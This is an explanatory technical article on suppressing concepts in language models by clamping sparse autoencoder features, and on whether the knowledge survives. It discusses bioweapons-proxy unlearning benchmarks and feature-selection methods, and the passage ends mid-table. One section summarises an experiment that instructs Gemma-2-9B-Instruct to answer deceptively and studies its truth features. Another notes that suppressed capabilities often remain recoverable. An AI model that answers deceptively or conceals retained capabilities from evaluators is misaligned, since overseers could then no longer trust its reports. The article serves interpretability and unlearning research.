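# Suppressing concepts in AI models by switching off sparse features, and whether the capability survives

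## What is a sparse feature, and what does it mean to switch one off?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to rewrite the internal activity of a larger network as a sum of a few parts, drawn from a dictionary of thousands or millions. Each entry in the dictionary is a sparse feature. Many features correspond to something a person can name, such as a particular bridge, a typo in computer code, or talk of mutation and natural selection. The SAE also gives each feature a strength, which researchers can change while the larger network runs. When they lower a feature's strength far enough, a language model often stops producing text about the matching concept, or starts to answer questions about it incorrectly.

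Switching off features is of practical interest for unlearning, a loose name for any attempt to make a trained model behave as though it lacked certain knowledge. Models learn hazardous biology, private data and copyrighted text during training, and training a new model without that material usually costs too much. Switching off features is far cheaper, but the model may still have knowledge it no longer shows. Understanding why requires knowing exactly what the edit changes.

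### The residual stream and superposition

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of thousands of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Lee (2024), in *Anthropic decoded the vectors Claude uses to represent abstract concepts*, describes the process as a running total that each layer adds to or subtracts from, and the model predicts the next token from the final sum. This running total is called the residual stream. Later layers receive the results of earlier ones only through it, so a change to the vector partway through the stack reaches every later layer.

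A language model rarely has a single neuron that can be switched off to remove one concept, because each neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) attributes this to networks representing more concepts than they have dimensions. A space of a thousand dimensions can hold only a thousand directions at exact right angles to one another, but vastly more that are almost at right angles. A network can therefore give each concept its own direction and still hold more concepts than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. This causes interference, meaning that when one concept is active, others whose directions overlap with it look slightly active too.

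Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in networks small enough to inspect completely. One network had to represent five features of differing importance in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, it represented the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was usually zero, it represented more of them, despite some interference. This worked because two rare features seldom occur together and the network's nonlinear step can filter out small amounts of noise. Elhage and colleagues did not know how much of this carries over to real models, but later evidence is consistent with it. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, then a production model from Anthropic, and compared a random subset of features with every neuron in the preceding layers. For 82% of the features,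 even the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less. Switching off neurons would have missed most of these concepts or affected several at once.

### How an SAE encodes and decodes

An SAE tries to recover the overlapping directions from examples. It has two parts. The encoder takes the residual-stream vector x at one token and computes an activation for every feature i:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · x + aᵢ)

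Here wᵢ is a learned vector that works as a template, aᵢ is a learned offset, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. A feature is thus either silent or active to some positive degree. The decoder then rebuilds the vector from the active features:

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Each dᵢ is the feature's direction, a vector of length one, and b is a constant. What the decoder fails to reproduce is the reconstruction error:

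ε(x) = x − x̂

Training adjusts all the weights to make the following loss small, on average over a very large number of activations:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)

The first term penalises bad reconstruction. The second penalises activity, so that the SAE learns to reconstruct each vector from few features, and λ sets the balance between the two. Templeton and colleagues multiply each activation in the second term by the length of its decoder vector. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty without increasing sparsity, by shrinking the activations and lengthening the decoder vectors to match. Other work, including *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues, 2025), penalises the number of active features instead of their total strength. Researchers don't specify which concepts the SAE should learn, so they label the features afterwards, mostly by reading the texts that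 activate them most strongly.

The three SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet had about 1, 4 and 34 million features. On an average token, fewer than 300 features were active, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations. As much as a third of the variance may therefore have been left in the reconstruction error, which no feature describes. In the largest SAE, about 65% of the features never fired in a sample of ten million tokens. Templeton and colleagues also thought it quite likely that they had found orders of magnitude fewer features than the model contains.

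Feature labels also call for caution. Templeton and colleagues showed, for example, that when the Golden Gate Bridge feature fires strongly, the text is almost always about the bridge. They found it much harder to establish that the feature fires whenever a text is about the bridge, and offered only a basic check, which was that it fired on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages. This second claim matters more for blocking a concept, because switching off a feature has no effect on text that discusses the concept without activating the feature.

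### Editing a feature

To edit a feature, researchers run the model up to the layer that the SAE was trained on, encode the vector, replace the chosen activations with new values f′ᵢ, decode, and add back the reconstruction error:

x′ = b + Σᵢ f′ᵢ dᵢ + ε(x)

The remaining layers then run on x′ instead of x. Without the last term the model would lose everything the SAE fails to capture, and its general performance would suffer even if nobody had changed a single feature. With it, everything cancels except the edited features, and the formula reduces to

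x′ = x + Σᵢ (f′ᵢ − fᵢ(x)) dᵢ

Suppose a feature has unit direction d and an activation of 6 at some token. Zero ablation sets the activation to 0, a change of 0 − 6 = −6, so the residual stream loses 6d, the feature's whole contribution to the SAE's reconstruction. Clamping fixes the activation at a chosen value. A clamp at −20 changes the activation by −20 − 6 = −26, so the stream loses 26d. The encoder cannot produce −20 itself, because ReLU rules out negative activations. The vector now points away from the concept, and later layers may receive an input unlike any in training. Neither intervention changes the reconstruction error ε(x).

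Two consequences follow from the arithmetic. Superposition makes strong clamps spill over. If a second concept has a direction whose overlap with d is 0.1, zero ablation lowers the reading along that direction by 0.6, while the clamp lowers it by 2.6, enough to cancel an unrelated feature with an activation of 2. Zero ablation has the opposite weakness. Templeton and colleagues note that a penalty on total activation makes SAEs systematically underestimate how active a feature is. If the concept was really present at strength 7 and the SAE registered 6, then setting the feature to zero leaves 1d behind in the reconstruction error. (On biology questions, zero ablation has in fact done very little.)

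Researchers also differ over where to apply the change. Templeton and colleagues clamped a feature at every token of every input. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, clamped it only at tokens where it was already active, so the encoder determines where to intervene and the decoder direction determines how the model's activations change. Muhamed and colleagues added the condition that the selected features be active on a large enough share of the input's tokens. This is conditional clamping, and it avoids intervening on texts that mention the unwanted concept only in passing.

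The best-known demonstration that such edits change behaviour amplified a feature rather than suppressing it. Templeton and colleagues clamped the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its maximum observed activation, and Claude 3 Sonnet began to identify itself as the bridge. Anthropic opened a version of the model to the public for 24 hours in May 2024, and Lee recounts that it mentioned the bridge in its answer to any question. A less famous experiment in the same work bears more directly on suppression. The researchers gave the model a short program with a misspelled variable name, which would normally lead it to predict an error message, and clamped a feature for code errors to minus five times its maximum. The model instead predicted the output of the correct program. With a slightly different prompt, it rewrote the program with the spelling corrected. The clamp stopped the model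 from reporting the mistake, but the model could still fix it. This is only one example, and the researchers warn that the rewriting depended on details of the prompt, but it shows that a model may still be able to do something that no longer appears in its output.

### Suppression and removal

An edit may affect what the model outputs, what it can still work out internally, and what its weights store, and it can affect some of these without affecting the others. A model with clamped features may pick the wrong answer to a question about viruses while the right answer remains recoverable from its activations, perhaps from unclamped features or from the reconstruction error. The weights, the fixed numbers that training produced, may still store everything they did before.

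An edit made while the model runs does not change its weights. Farrell and colleagues say that their method changes only activations and that the original knowledge is still in the weights. Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2025) conclude in *CRISP* that run-time edits are therefore ineffective for models whose weights the developer publishes, since anyone who downloads the model can run it without the edit. If the developer keeps the weights and sells access through an interface, users cannot remove the edit, and the question is whether they can get the knowledge out despite it.

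Suppression means that the behaviour no longer appears under the edit, whatever the model could still do. Removal is a much stricter standard, met only if nobody can bring the behaviour back with less effort than it would take to teach it to a model that never had it. This comparison is needed because almost any model can learn almost anything with enough further training, so relearning is evidence against removal only when it is suspiciously easy.

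Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, draw the line between removal and suppression differently. They use "removal" for eliminating the influence of particular training data on a model's parameters, and "suppression" for limiting its outputs. The usual "gold standard" for removal in this sense is to retrain from scratch without the data. They point out that even this doesn't guarantee what the model will output, because models can generalise beyond their training data. For example, a model trained without any copyrighted pictures of Spiderman might still draw something very like him. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, reserve "machine unlearning" for methods that produce a model approximately indistinguishable from one retrained without a precisely specified set of documents. A request to forget bioweapons knowledge specifies no such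 set, and someone has to decide whether ordinary chemistry goes too. By their standard, feature clamping belongs with output filters and guardrails, which control a deployed system without changing its parameters, and does not count as unlearning.

Their complaint about vocabulary is fair, and it matters in practice because papers that claim unlearning often test only for suppression. But developers of potentially dangerous models worry about capabilities, and retraining-equivalence is an awkward standard for a capability that draws on thousands of scattered documents. A standard based on how hard the capability is to recover can at least be tested. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning for language models, presents suppression more favorably, as the pragmatic choice where full erasure is hard to guarantee, and notes that it can act on the input, the hidden state or the output. Feature clamping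 acts on the hidden state.

Work on image classifiers shows that the distinction is more than verbal. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) tested 12 unlearning methods by using SAEs to find the features specific to a supposedly forgotten class, then steering those features while the treated model ran. For most of the methods, the forgotten class came back at a high rate, so those methods had changed the final decision but left the underlying representation in place. Tests of the outputs alone had missed this. Image classifiers choose among a fixed set of labels, though, which makes them a much simpler case than language models.

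### The measuring tools

Most experiments on feature suppression use a forget set, which contains texts on the concept to be suppressed, and a retain set, which contains texts on which the model should stay unchanged. Farrell and colleagues used papers related to bioweapons as the forget set and Wikipedia text as the retain set. Ashuach and colleagues used general biology as their retain set. This is a harder test, because an edit that damages the model's knowledge of all biology would go unnoticed on Wikipedia articles about other subjects.

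The usual test of forgetting is WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (Nathaniel Li and colleagues, 2024). It has 1,273 four-option multiple-choice questions on topics such as bioterrorism, genetics, viral vectors and potential pandemic pathogens. The test is a proxy because its questions cover knowledge adjacent to the hazard, and a model could score worse on them for many reasons. Yoon and colleagues therefore class it as a measure of capability suppression. To detect side effects, researchers use MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a general-knowledge test in the same format. Farrell and colleagues used its questions about US history, geography, computer science and human aging. They also measured how much worse the edited model became at predicting 50,000 tokens of ordinary web text.

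The small open model gemma-2b-it answers 560 of the 1,273 biology questions correctly, or 44%, where blind guessing would give about 25%. Many of its correct answers are therefore lucky guesses, which reflect no knowledge that could be suppressed. To filter these out, Farrell and colleagues kept only the questions that the unedited model answers correctly under all 24 orderings of the four options. This leaves 172 questions for gemma-2b-it. Muhamed and colleagues count 522 for the later gemma-2-2b-it.

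The filter removes lucky guesses, but a model that had lost all its virology knowledge could still answer some of the remaining questions. For 39 of those 172 questions, gemma-2b-it chose the correct option under all 24 orderings even when the researchers left out the question itself. Options such as "All of the above" are usually right in this test, and the longest option is right 42% of the time.

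The filter also changes what a score means. The unedited model scores 100% on filtered questions by construction, so a score of 30% after an edit means it now fails 70% of the questions it reliably knew. Ashuach and colleagues use unfiltered questions, on which the base model Gemma-2-2B starts at about 55%, so a fall to 30% is a drop of only about 25 points. An edited model can fail by guessing, in which case it should get about 6 of the 24 orderings right for each question, or by swapping one belief for another, in which case it will be consistently wrong. Farrell and colleagues left open which of these an unlearning method should aim for.

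The standard comparison is RMU, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, which Li and colleagues introduced along with the test. Unlike clamping, RMU changes the weights. It fine-tunes three layers of the model on two goals at once. On forget-set text, training pushes the activations towards a fixed random direction u, stretched by a factor c. On retain-set text, it holds the activations close to those of the original model. With h for the activation in the model under training and h₀ for the activation in the original, the loss is

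‖h − c·u‖² on the forget set + α ‖h − h₀‖² on the retain set

where α sets how much weight the second goal gets. The later layers then receive something close to noise whenever the text concerns the forgotten subject. On gemma-2b-it the method sharply lowers the WMDP-Bio score and leaves the unrelated MMLU questions intact. It also leads the model to answer "A" on 62% of the questions, against 25% before, which looks more like a scrambled signal than like simple ignorance. Yoon and colleagues call this class of methods obfuscation. RMU alters the weights and clamping does not, but a change to the weights is no proof of removal either.

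## How are the features behind a concept chosen?

An SAE does not come with a list of which features correspond to which concepts. The one that Muhamed and colleagues applied to gemma-2-2b-it has about 16,000 features, and their method clamps 20 of them. Suppressing a model's knowledge of bioweapons requires finding those few, and a poor choice either leaves the knowledge in use or damages something else. Some selection rules are based on when a feature fires, and others on how the model's output changes when someone alters the feature. The two kinds of rule can select different features, because a feature may be a reliable sign of a topic and still have little influence on what the model writes about it.

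Farrell and colleagues ran a small check of whether the choice of features matters. Strongly clamping a feature for evolution and natural selection made gemma-2b-it pick a wrong answer to a question about antibiotic resistance in bats. They then clamped randomly chosen features that were also active on the question. Some had no effect, and others changed the answer but did a lot of damage elsewhere. Only the biology-related features changed the answer with little damage elsewhere.

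### Choosing by when a feature fires

Farrell and colleagues select features by how often they fire. They run the model over the forget set and the retain set and record the share of tokens on which each feature fires. They discard features that fire on more than a set share of retain-set tokens, such as 1%, and rank the rest by how often they fire on the forget set. They then clamp the top 10, 20 or 50. Without the discarding step, features for punctuation and common grammar would rank highest, because they fire constantly on all text, including papers about bioweapons.

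The choice of features depends heavily on the retain set. Little of Wikipedia is about biology, so a feature for cells or genes could easily fire on fewer than 1% of Wikipedia's tokens and pass the filter. The rule may therefore select features for biology in general instead of hazardous biology. It also doesn't account for how strongly a feature fires.

Muhamed and colleagues take strength into account by averaging each feature's squared activation over the tokens of each set:

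Fⱼ = mean of fⱼ² on the forget set

Rⱼ = mean of fⱼ² on the retain set

importance ratio = Fⱼ / max(Rⱼ, ε)

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. The method keeps the features whose ratio is in the top 5%, about 800 of the 16,000, and selects the 20 of these with the highest Fⱼ. Squaring the activations favours features that fire rarely but strongly. A feature that fires at strength 10 on 1% of forget-set tokens scores 1, while one that fires at strength 1 on 10% of them scores 0.1, even though it fires ten times as often.

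The justification for squaring uses Fisher information, which measures how sharply the probability of some data changes as a parameter changes. Suppose the model's activations equal the SAE's reconstruction plus Gaussian noise, with variance σ² in each of D dimensions. Hold the encoder fixed and let the decoder directions vary freely. The gradient of the log-probability with respect to the direction dⱼ is then (fⱼ/σ²)(x − x̂). The noise has an expected squared length of Dσ², so the total Fisher information for that direction is

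(D/σ²) · E[fⱼ²]

This concerns the SAE's reconstruction, and says nothing yet about the model's output. To get there, Muhamed and colleagues assume that the output is also Gaussian, with variance s², and that each unit of feature j shifts its mean by the same vector uⱼ in every context and on both sets. Zero ablation then shifts the mean by fⱼuⱼ. The expected KL divergence, a measure of how far the output distribution has moved, is

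Influence(j) = ‖uⱼ‖² · E[fⱼ²] / (2s²)

The proof also holds the other features and the reconstruction error fixed, and assumes that the error is small and that features barely interact.

Even granting all this, squared activation measures influence only up to the factor ‖uⱼ‖², which differs from feature to feature. This factor cancels in the importance ratio, which has the same feature in its numerator and denominator, but not in the final sort, which compares different features by Fⱼ alone. A feature with a mean squared activation of 4 and a uⱼ of length 1 ranks above one with a mean squared activation of 1 and a uⱼ of length 3, although by the formula the second has more than twice the influence (9 against 4). The theorem also covers only activations between zero and the observed value, whereas the method clamps features to values as low as −500. Muhamed and colleagues call squared activation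 a proxy, and the mathematics is better read as motivation for the rule than as proof that it finds the right features.

The measured benefit of this selection method is modest. To isolate the effect of selection, Muhamed and colleagues applied Farrell and colleagues' simpler clamping to the features they had selected. Accuracy on WMDP-Bio was on average 8% lower than with features chosen by counting, with a similar loss of general knowledge.

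CRISP, the method of Ashuach and colleagues, uses both counts and strengths. For each feature it computes two scores:

count difference = (firings on the forget set) − (firings on the retain set)

activation ratio = (total activation on the forget set) / (total activation on the retain set + ε)

At each of several layers, the method takes the k features with the largest count difference and keeps those whose ratio is at least 3. For biology in Gemma-2-2B, the best setting was k = 30 at each of six layers, which selects up to 180 features. The count difference uses raw counts, so the two sets of texts need to be about the same size. Ashuach and colleagues sampled 5,000 biology texts for each set and cut every text to at most 1,000 characters.

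In an invented example, feature A fires 900 times on the forget set with a mean strength of 5, and 20 times on the retain set with a mean strength of 2. Its count difference is 900 − 20 = 880. Its total activations are 4,500 and 40, so its ratio is 112.5. The table compares A with two other invented features, for sets of 100,000 tokens each. The mean squares are calculated as if every firing had the mean strength.

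| Feature | Forget-set firings (strength) | Retain-set firings (strength) | Share of retain-set tokens | Ratio of mean squares | Count difference | Activation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 (5) | 20 (2) | 0.02% | 281 | 880 | 112.5 |
| B | 5,000 (2) | 4,000 (2) | 4% | 1.25 | 1,000 | 1.25 |
| C | 8,000 (6) | 1,500 (0.5) | 1.5% | 768 | 6,500 | 64 |

Feature B behaves like a feature for scientific formatting. Its count difference is larger than A's, and only the ratio threshold removes it. The ratio alone would also be insufficient, because a feature that fired three times on the forget set and never on the retain set would have an enormous ratio but almost no effect. Feature C could be a virus feature that also responds weakly to ordinary medicine. CRISP would keep it, and it has the highest ratio of mean squares of the three, but a 1% cut-off discards it.

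All three rules need only forward passes through the model, and they are easy to extend to new material. Muhamed and colleagues simulated four successive unlearning requests on news articles. Updating the running averages and choosing the features again worked about as well as choosing features separately for each request and pooling them.

### Searching the labels

A developer without a forget set can search the features' written descriptions, for example on Neuronpedia, a public website for inspecting features. Muhamed and colleagues searched it for "Biology" and clamped the top 20 results, with labels such as "Scientific terms and concepts related to biology". After tuning, this suppressed more WMDP-Bio answers than RMU or the method of Farrell and colleagues. But tuning meant trying nine thresholds for when to intervene. The best was 60% for biology and 20% for cybersecurity, so someone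 with no test data would not have known which to use. The labels also describe biology at large, and none mentions weapons. The accompanying MMLU questions were mostly about other subjects, so a loss of ordinary biology would barely have lowered the score.

Labels can also be misleading. Ashuach and colleagues looked up the ten most salient features that CRISP had selected for biosecurity at layer 14 of Gemma-2-2B. Neuronpedia described feature 4008 as concerning flowers and their seasonal behaviour, but the feature also fired on texts about viral replication and genome transcription. Feature 11127 was described as concerning financial crises, but it also fired on texts about poisonings, terrorist attacks and missile alerts. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that these features may mix several concepts, or that the descriptions don't capture how activation depends on context. Three more of the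 ten have labels with no obvious link to disease: economic inequality, ongoing commitments, and technical codes.

A search for "virus" would miss feature 4008. A search could also select a feature whose label is suitable but which responds to something the label leaves out, and clamping the feature would affect that too. Even an accurate label may cover more than the hazard. For example, another of the ten features concerns vaccines and immunisation, which a developer would presumably want the model to keep discussing.

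### Choosing by what a feature does

A feature's label usually summarises the texts that activate it. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes what activates a feature from how the feature affects what the model writes. It uses the logit lens, which lists the tokens a feature's direction would promote if it went straight to the model's output layer. An input score measures how well the feature's activations match those tokens, and an output score measures how well the tokens match the text the model produces when the feature is turned up.

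Arad and colleagues found that features with high output scores were much better for steering, which means pushing the model's text towards a concept. Features with high input scores were relatively ineffective, even when they looked relevant. Dropping features with low output scores made steering two to three times as effective, and about as effective as supervised methods. The study tested single residual-stream features in the Gemma 2 models and turned them up, so the result may not hold for switching features off.

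*Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* reports a similar gap for whole SAEs. SAEs that scored higher on interpretability were only slightly more useful for steering, with a rank correlation of about 0.3, where 1 means identical rankings. Across three language models, choosing features by how much amplifying them changed the model's next-token probabilities improved steering by 52.52% over choosing them by output score.

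Testing features one at a time is slow. Attribution is a shortcut that uses gradients, which estimate how much an output would change if a feature's activation rose slightly. One backward pass through the model gives the gradient for every feature at once. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, used such a score in an experiment with true and false statements:

Gᵢ = mean of |∂M/∂fᵢ|, where M = logit(True) − logit(False)

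A logit is the score that a model gives a token before turning scores into probabilities, so M is positive when the model scores "True" higher. Gᵢ estimates the sensitivity that squared activation leaves out, but it ignores how often a feature fires. A feature can have a steep gradient and hardly ever fire, so switching it off rarely changes anything. In this experiment, the gradient ranking had a correlation of only 0.07 with the features' mean activation. If that also holds for biology, a feature's activation is a poor guide to its influence.

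Tiwari and colleagues tested whether the features that reveal a concept also drive behaviour. Following a procedure from earlier research, they trained a linear probe, a classifier based on a weighted sum of the model's activations, to detect whether a statement is true. They instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer deceptively and gave it 1,600 factual statements. They then ranked the 16,384 features of an SAE at layer 20 by how closely each feature's direction aligned with the probe's weights, and separately by Gᵢ. The top 100 features in each ranking had 12 in common. Fewer than one would be expected by chance, but the other 88 features most aligned with the probe were not among the 100 to which the answer was most sensitive.

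Zero ablation confirmed the difference. Switching off 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped the model's answer on 13% of statements, and switching off 54 flipped 27%. Switching off features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and switching off random features flipped 1%. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the edits had not simply broken it. The probe-only features affected the probe's reading about five times as much as the shared features did. When Tiwari and colleagues chose features on half the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap narrowed, with shared features flipping 12.2% of answers and probe-only features flipping 8.5%.

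In a sample of 800 statements, switching off 16 shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. This did not make the model honest, because the features carried evidence for "True", and without it the model leaned towards "False" whether or not that was correct. Combining the probe with activation data also gave a better choice of features. The 16 features selected for their actual contribution to the probe's reading flipped 17.6% of answers, compared with 6.1% for the 16 most closely aligned with the probe.

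This experiment concerned a single binary answer and did not test the rules that unlearning researchers use. But those rules share the weakness it exposes, since they measure how well a feature marks the forget set without taking the output into account. Strong clamping partly makes up for this by adding a large vector to the residual stream, whatever the feature normally does. To test how much the direction of that vector matters, Farrell and colleagues used the selected biology features to determine when to intervene, but clamped randomly chosen features in their place. On gemma-2-2b-it, this suppressed far fewer answers and did more damage to ordinary text. On gemma-2b-it, random directions worked just as well, which suggests that the selected features had mainly served to detect when to intervene.

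### Split and absorbed features

Even a good score can miss part of a concept if the SAE has spread it over several features, each covering a part of the concept or a particular context. This is called feature splitting. Six of the 20 labels from the "Biology" search contain the phrase "biological processes", which looks like splitting, though vague labelling could produce the same pattern.

Splitting causes problems for any rule that ends by taking the top few features. Suppose feature A were split into ten features that shared its firings equally. Each would fire 90 times on the forget set and twice on the retain set. The activation ratio would still be 112.5, but the count difference would fall from 880 to 88, and all ten might drop out of the top 30. Ranking by frequency or by mean squared activation has the same problem.

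Feature absorption is harder to notice. It occurs when a narrow feature fires in place of a broader one on inputs where the broader one should also fire. The SAE's training loss encourages this. Suppose that representing a text about smallpox takes a general virus direction at strength 3 and a smallpox direction, at right angles to it, at strength 4. Using two features adds 3λ + 4λ = 7λ to the sparsity penalty. A single feature that points along the sum of the two gives the same reconstruction at strength 5 and adds only 5λ. After training, the virus feature may fire on influenza and measles but not on smallpox. Its label would still look right, because everything that activates it would be about viruses. Clamping it would not suppress the smallpox concept, and the smallpox feature might be too rare to rank highly.

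Selecting more features helps only up to a point. Muhamed and colleagues found that about 20 features worked well for both biology and cybersecurity. With 10, the method sometimes suppressed less, and with 30, it began to harm performance on the retain set when clamping was strong. In the true-or-false experiment, the share of flipped answers peaked at about 96 shared features and then fell, because the lower-ranked features pushed the answer the other way.

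### Choosing again in another SAE

Two SAEs trained on the same activations from different random starting points (seeds) learn different features. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) tested whether switching off a feature in one SAE has the same effect as switching off its closest counterpart in another. Li used the image encoders DINOv2 and SigLIP, which turn pictures into vectors, so the numbers may not apply to language models.

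Li trained five SAEs in each of three settings and sampled 128 features from each. An algorithm paired every feature with one in each of the other four SAEs, making the directions within pairs as similar as possible overall. This gave 2,560 pairs per setting. Li then zero-ablated both members of each pair separately and compared the resulting changes δ and δ′ in the encoder's output:

error = Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²

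A pair passed if the error was at most 0.25, meaning that the two changes differed by no more than half the size of the first. At layer 6 of DINOv2, 304 pairs (12%) passed, compared with 1,057 (41%) at layer 11 of SigLIP and 1,790 (70%) at layer 11 of DINOv2, where the dictionary was smaller. No pairs passed when Li shuffled the pairings, so the matches are far from arbitrary. But of the 640 features sampled in each setting, only 50, 211 and 368 respectively passed with their counterparts in all four other SAEs.

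Similar directions are not enough, because two features can point the same way and fire on different parts of an image. Li captures this with a version of the error measured at the edited layer itself:

layer error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the cosine between the two directions, ρ is the cosine between the two features' activations across tokens, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. With r = 1 and c = 0.98, a pair with ρ = 0.95 has an error of about 0.14 and passes, while a pair with ρ = 0.7 has an error of about 0.63 and fails. This measure takes less compute, and it correctly predicted the result at the output for at least 98.7% of pairs in each setting.

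Splitting explains few of the failures. Li also tried to reproduce each ablation with a weighted combination of all the features in the other SAE. Each setting had between 544 and 2,048 pairs that matched poorly to begin with, and the combination produced a good match for at most 11 of them. But Li compared single features, and two sets of 20 features could still cover the same concept.

Dictionary size seems to matter more. At layer 11 of DINOv2, 41% of pairs passed with 6,144 features and 70% passed with 3,072, although Li had used the larger SAEs to develop the test. Farrell and colleagues suggest that wider SAEs, with more specific features, might improve unlearning. If language models follow the same pattern, those features would also depend more on the training run that produced them.

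## Is setting a feature to zero enough?

Zero ablation, the most literal way to switch a feature off, has made almost no difference to models' stored knowledge of biology, and Farrell and colleagues concluded that only negative values work. But on other tasks, such as matching trigger words to labels given in the prompt, zeroing as few as nine features can make a model fail most of the time. Whether zero is enough seems to depend on how much the behaviour relies on the chosen features and on what counts as failure in the test.

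### One feature on one question

Farrell and colleagues compared setting a feature to zero with setting it to negative values most closely on a single question about antibiotic resistance in bats. They used gemma-2b-it, a 2024 model with about two billion parameters, which is very small by today's standards. The question is what it means that captive bats carry less resistance than bats living near people. The correct option, A, is that human activity exerts selective pressure in favour of resistant bacteria. Feature 9163, in layer 9 of the model's 18, fires on text about evolution, mutation and natural selection. On this question it fires mainly on the words of option A.

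The researchers clamped the feature wherever it was active, first at 0 and then at lower and lower values, down to −200. Clamping at 0 had no noticeable effect, and the model still gave A a probability above 0.99. Values down to −5 made very little difference. Between −10 and −15, A began to lose probability to the wrong option, C, and at about −18 to −20 the model gave C a probability above 0.99. Stronger clamps left the answer roughly the same but raised the model's loss on ordinary web text more. This loss is the model's average error in predicting the next token. The increase caused by the clamp grew by several orders of magnitude but stayed very small in absolute terms. Accuracy on unrelated MMLU questions did not drop for clamps down to −30.

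The model went from putting nearly all its probability on the right answer to putting nearly all of it on a wrong one. If it had simply lost the fact, it should have spread its probability over the four options. Since the feature fires mainly on the text of option A, the clamp may have made that option read as though it were about something else, so the model picked the best of the other three. Farrell and colleagues did not test this explanation.

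### What a negative value adds

Farrell and colleagues recorded a maximum activation for feature 9163 of 10.88 on the biology questions and 2.6 on ordinary web text. Setting the feature to zero can therefore move the residual stream by at most about 11 units at any token. Clamping it to −20 moves the stream by 20 to 31 units. Ordinary text never produces a value of −20, because SAE feature activations can't be negative.

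Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all such edits on a common scale. They compare a unit's activation a on one prompt with its activation a′ on a matched prompt that differs only in the property of interest. Clamping the unit at v then covers this share of the natural difference:

k = (a − v) / (a − a′)

At k = 1, the unit has the value it would have had on the matched prompt. If a feature has an activation of 6 when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent, zero ablation gives k = 6/6 = 1, which matches its value in text without the concept. A clamp at −20 gives k = 26/6, or about 4.3, so it moves the activation more than four times as far. Ahmad and colleagues studied neurons and similar components, for which an activation of zero doesn't indicate that the concept is absent. If a neuron has activations of 4 and 2 on the two prompts, setting it to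 zero gives k = 4/2 = 2, twice the change needed to match the prompt without the concept.

A negative clamp could succeed simply by doing more of what zero ablation does. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, estimate the effect of an edit from gradients. With gₜ for the gradient of the model's output at token t, the estimate is

change in output ≈ Σₜ (f′ₜ − fₜ) (d · gₜ)

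A linear estimate, which assumes that a feature's effect is proportional to the change in its activation, gave the right sign for 91–97% of single-feature zero ablations that had any effect, across four pairs of models and SAEs. At a token where the feature's activation is 6, clamping it to −20 changes the activation by 26 instead of 6, so the estimate predicts an effect 4.3 times as large as setting it to zero. If the right answer led by 4 logits and zero ablation reduced that lead by 1, the clamp would reduce it by 4.3 according to the estimate, so only the clamp would change the answer.

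The clamp could also work because the added vector pushes the activity so far outside its usual range that later layers no longer process it properly. The sweep gives this some support. Farrell and colleagues report that the logit for A began to fall only between −10 and −15, whereas an effect proportional to the edit should have shifted the logits steadily from the start. But this result covers one feature on one question, and later layers can respond nonlinearly without breaking down.

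The control with random directions, described earlier, helps show whether disruption alone is enough. Clamping random features whenever the biology features fired was enough in gemma-2b-it but not in gemma-2-2b-it. This difference is hard to interpret because the two tests also used different SAEs and different ways of choosing features. For gemma-2b-it, Farrell and colleagues trained their own SAE at layer 9 and chose features by their estimated effect on the answers, keeping only those that caused no errors on unrelated questions. For gemma-2-2b-it, they used a layer 3 SAE trained on the base version of the model and chose the ten features by how often they fired.

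The gemma-2b-it result also seems to conflict with the single-question experiment in the same model, where clamping random features either did nothing or caused a lot of damage. But those random features fired at different tokens, whereas the later test intervened at the tokens where the biology features fired. Both results make sense if, in this model, which tokens were changed mattered more than the direction of the change. If so, the negative clamp is weak evidence about whether feature 9163 carries the knowledge needed for the question.

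Farrell and colleagues also tried multiplying the activation by a negative constant. This suppressed the concept about as much as clamping the activation to a fixed value, but it had more side effects, especially when applied to several features at once.

### Tasks on which zero is enough

In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) used zero ablation on tasks that a model learns from examples in its prompt. In the simplest task, the prompt contains a random string of words and later repeats part of it, and the model must produce the word that came next the first time. In another, the prompt assigns arbitrary labels to arbitrary pairs of trigger words. A third uses rules about invented categories ("Every storpist is a stopin"), and a fourth asks the model to translate single words after a few demonstrations.

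Hoang and colleagues used Gemma-2-2B and SAEs with about 65,000 features each. For every task, they selected features that were active at the final token of the prompt in at least 90% of examples, whatever the right answer was. They then set these features to zero at that token and added back the reconstruction error. They tested only examples that the unedited model answered correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. As a control, they zeroed the same number of other features with similar activation patterns, and repeated this 20 times. They ran the whole experiment on three kinds of SAE: a ReLU SAE, a TopK SAE, which keeps only a fixed number of the most active features, and a Matryoshka SAE, a TopK variant trained with nested dictionaries of increasing size.

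The table gives the accuracy after zero ablation, with the number of zeroed features and the average accuracy of the control in brackets.

| Task | ReLU | TopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying from a word string | 95.7% (5; 98.3%) | 65.1% (5; 95.7%) | 64.3% (4; 95.8%) |
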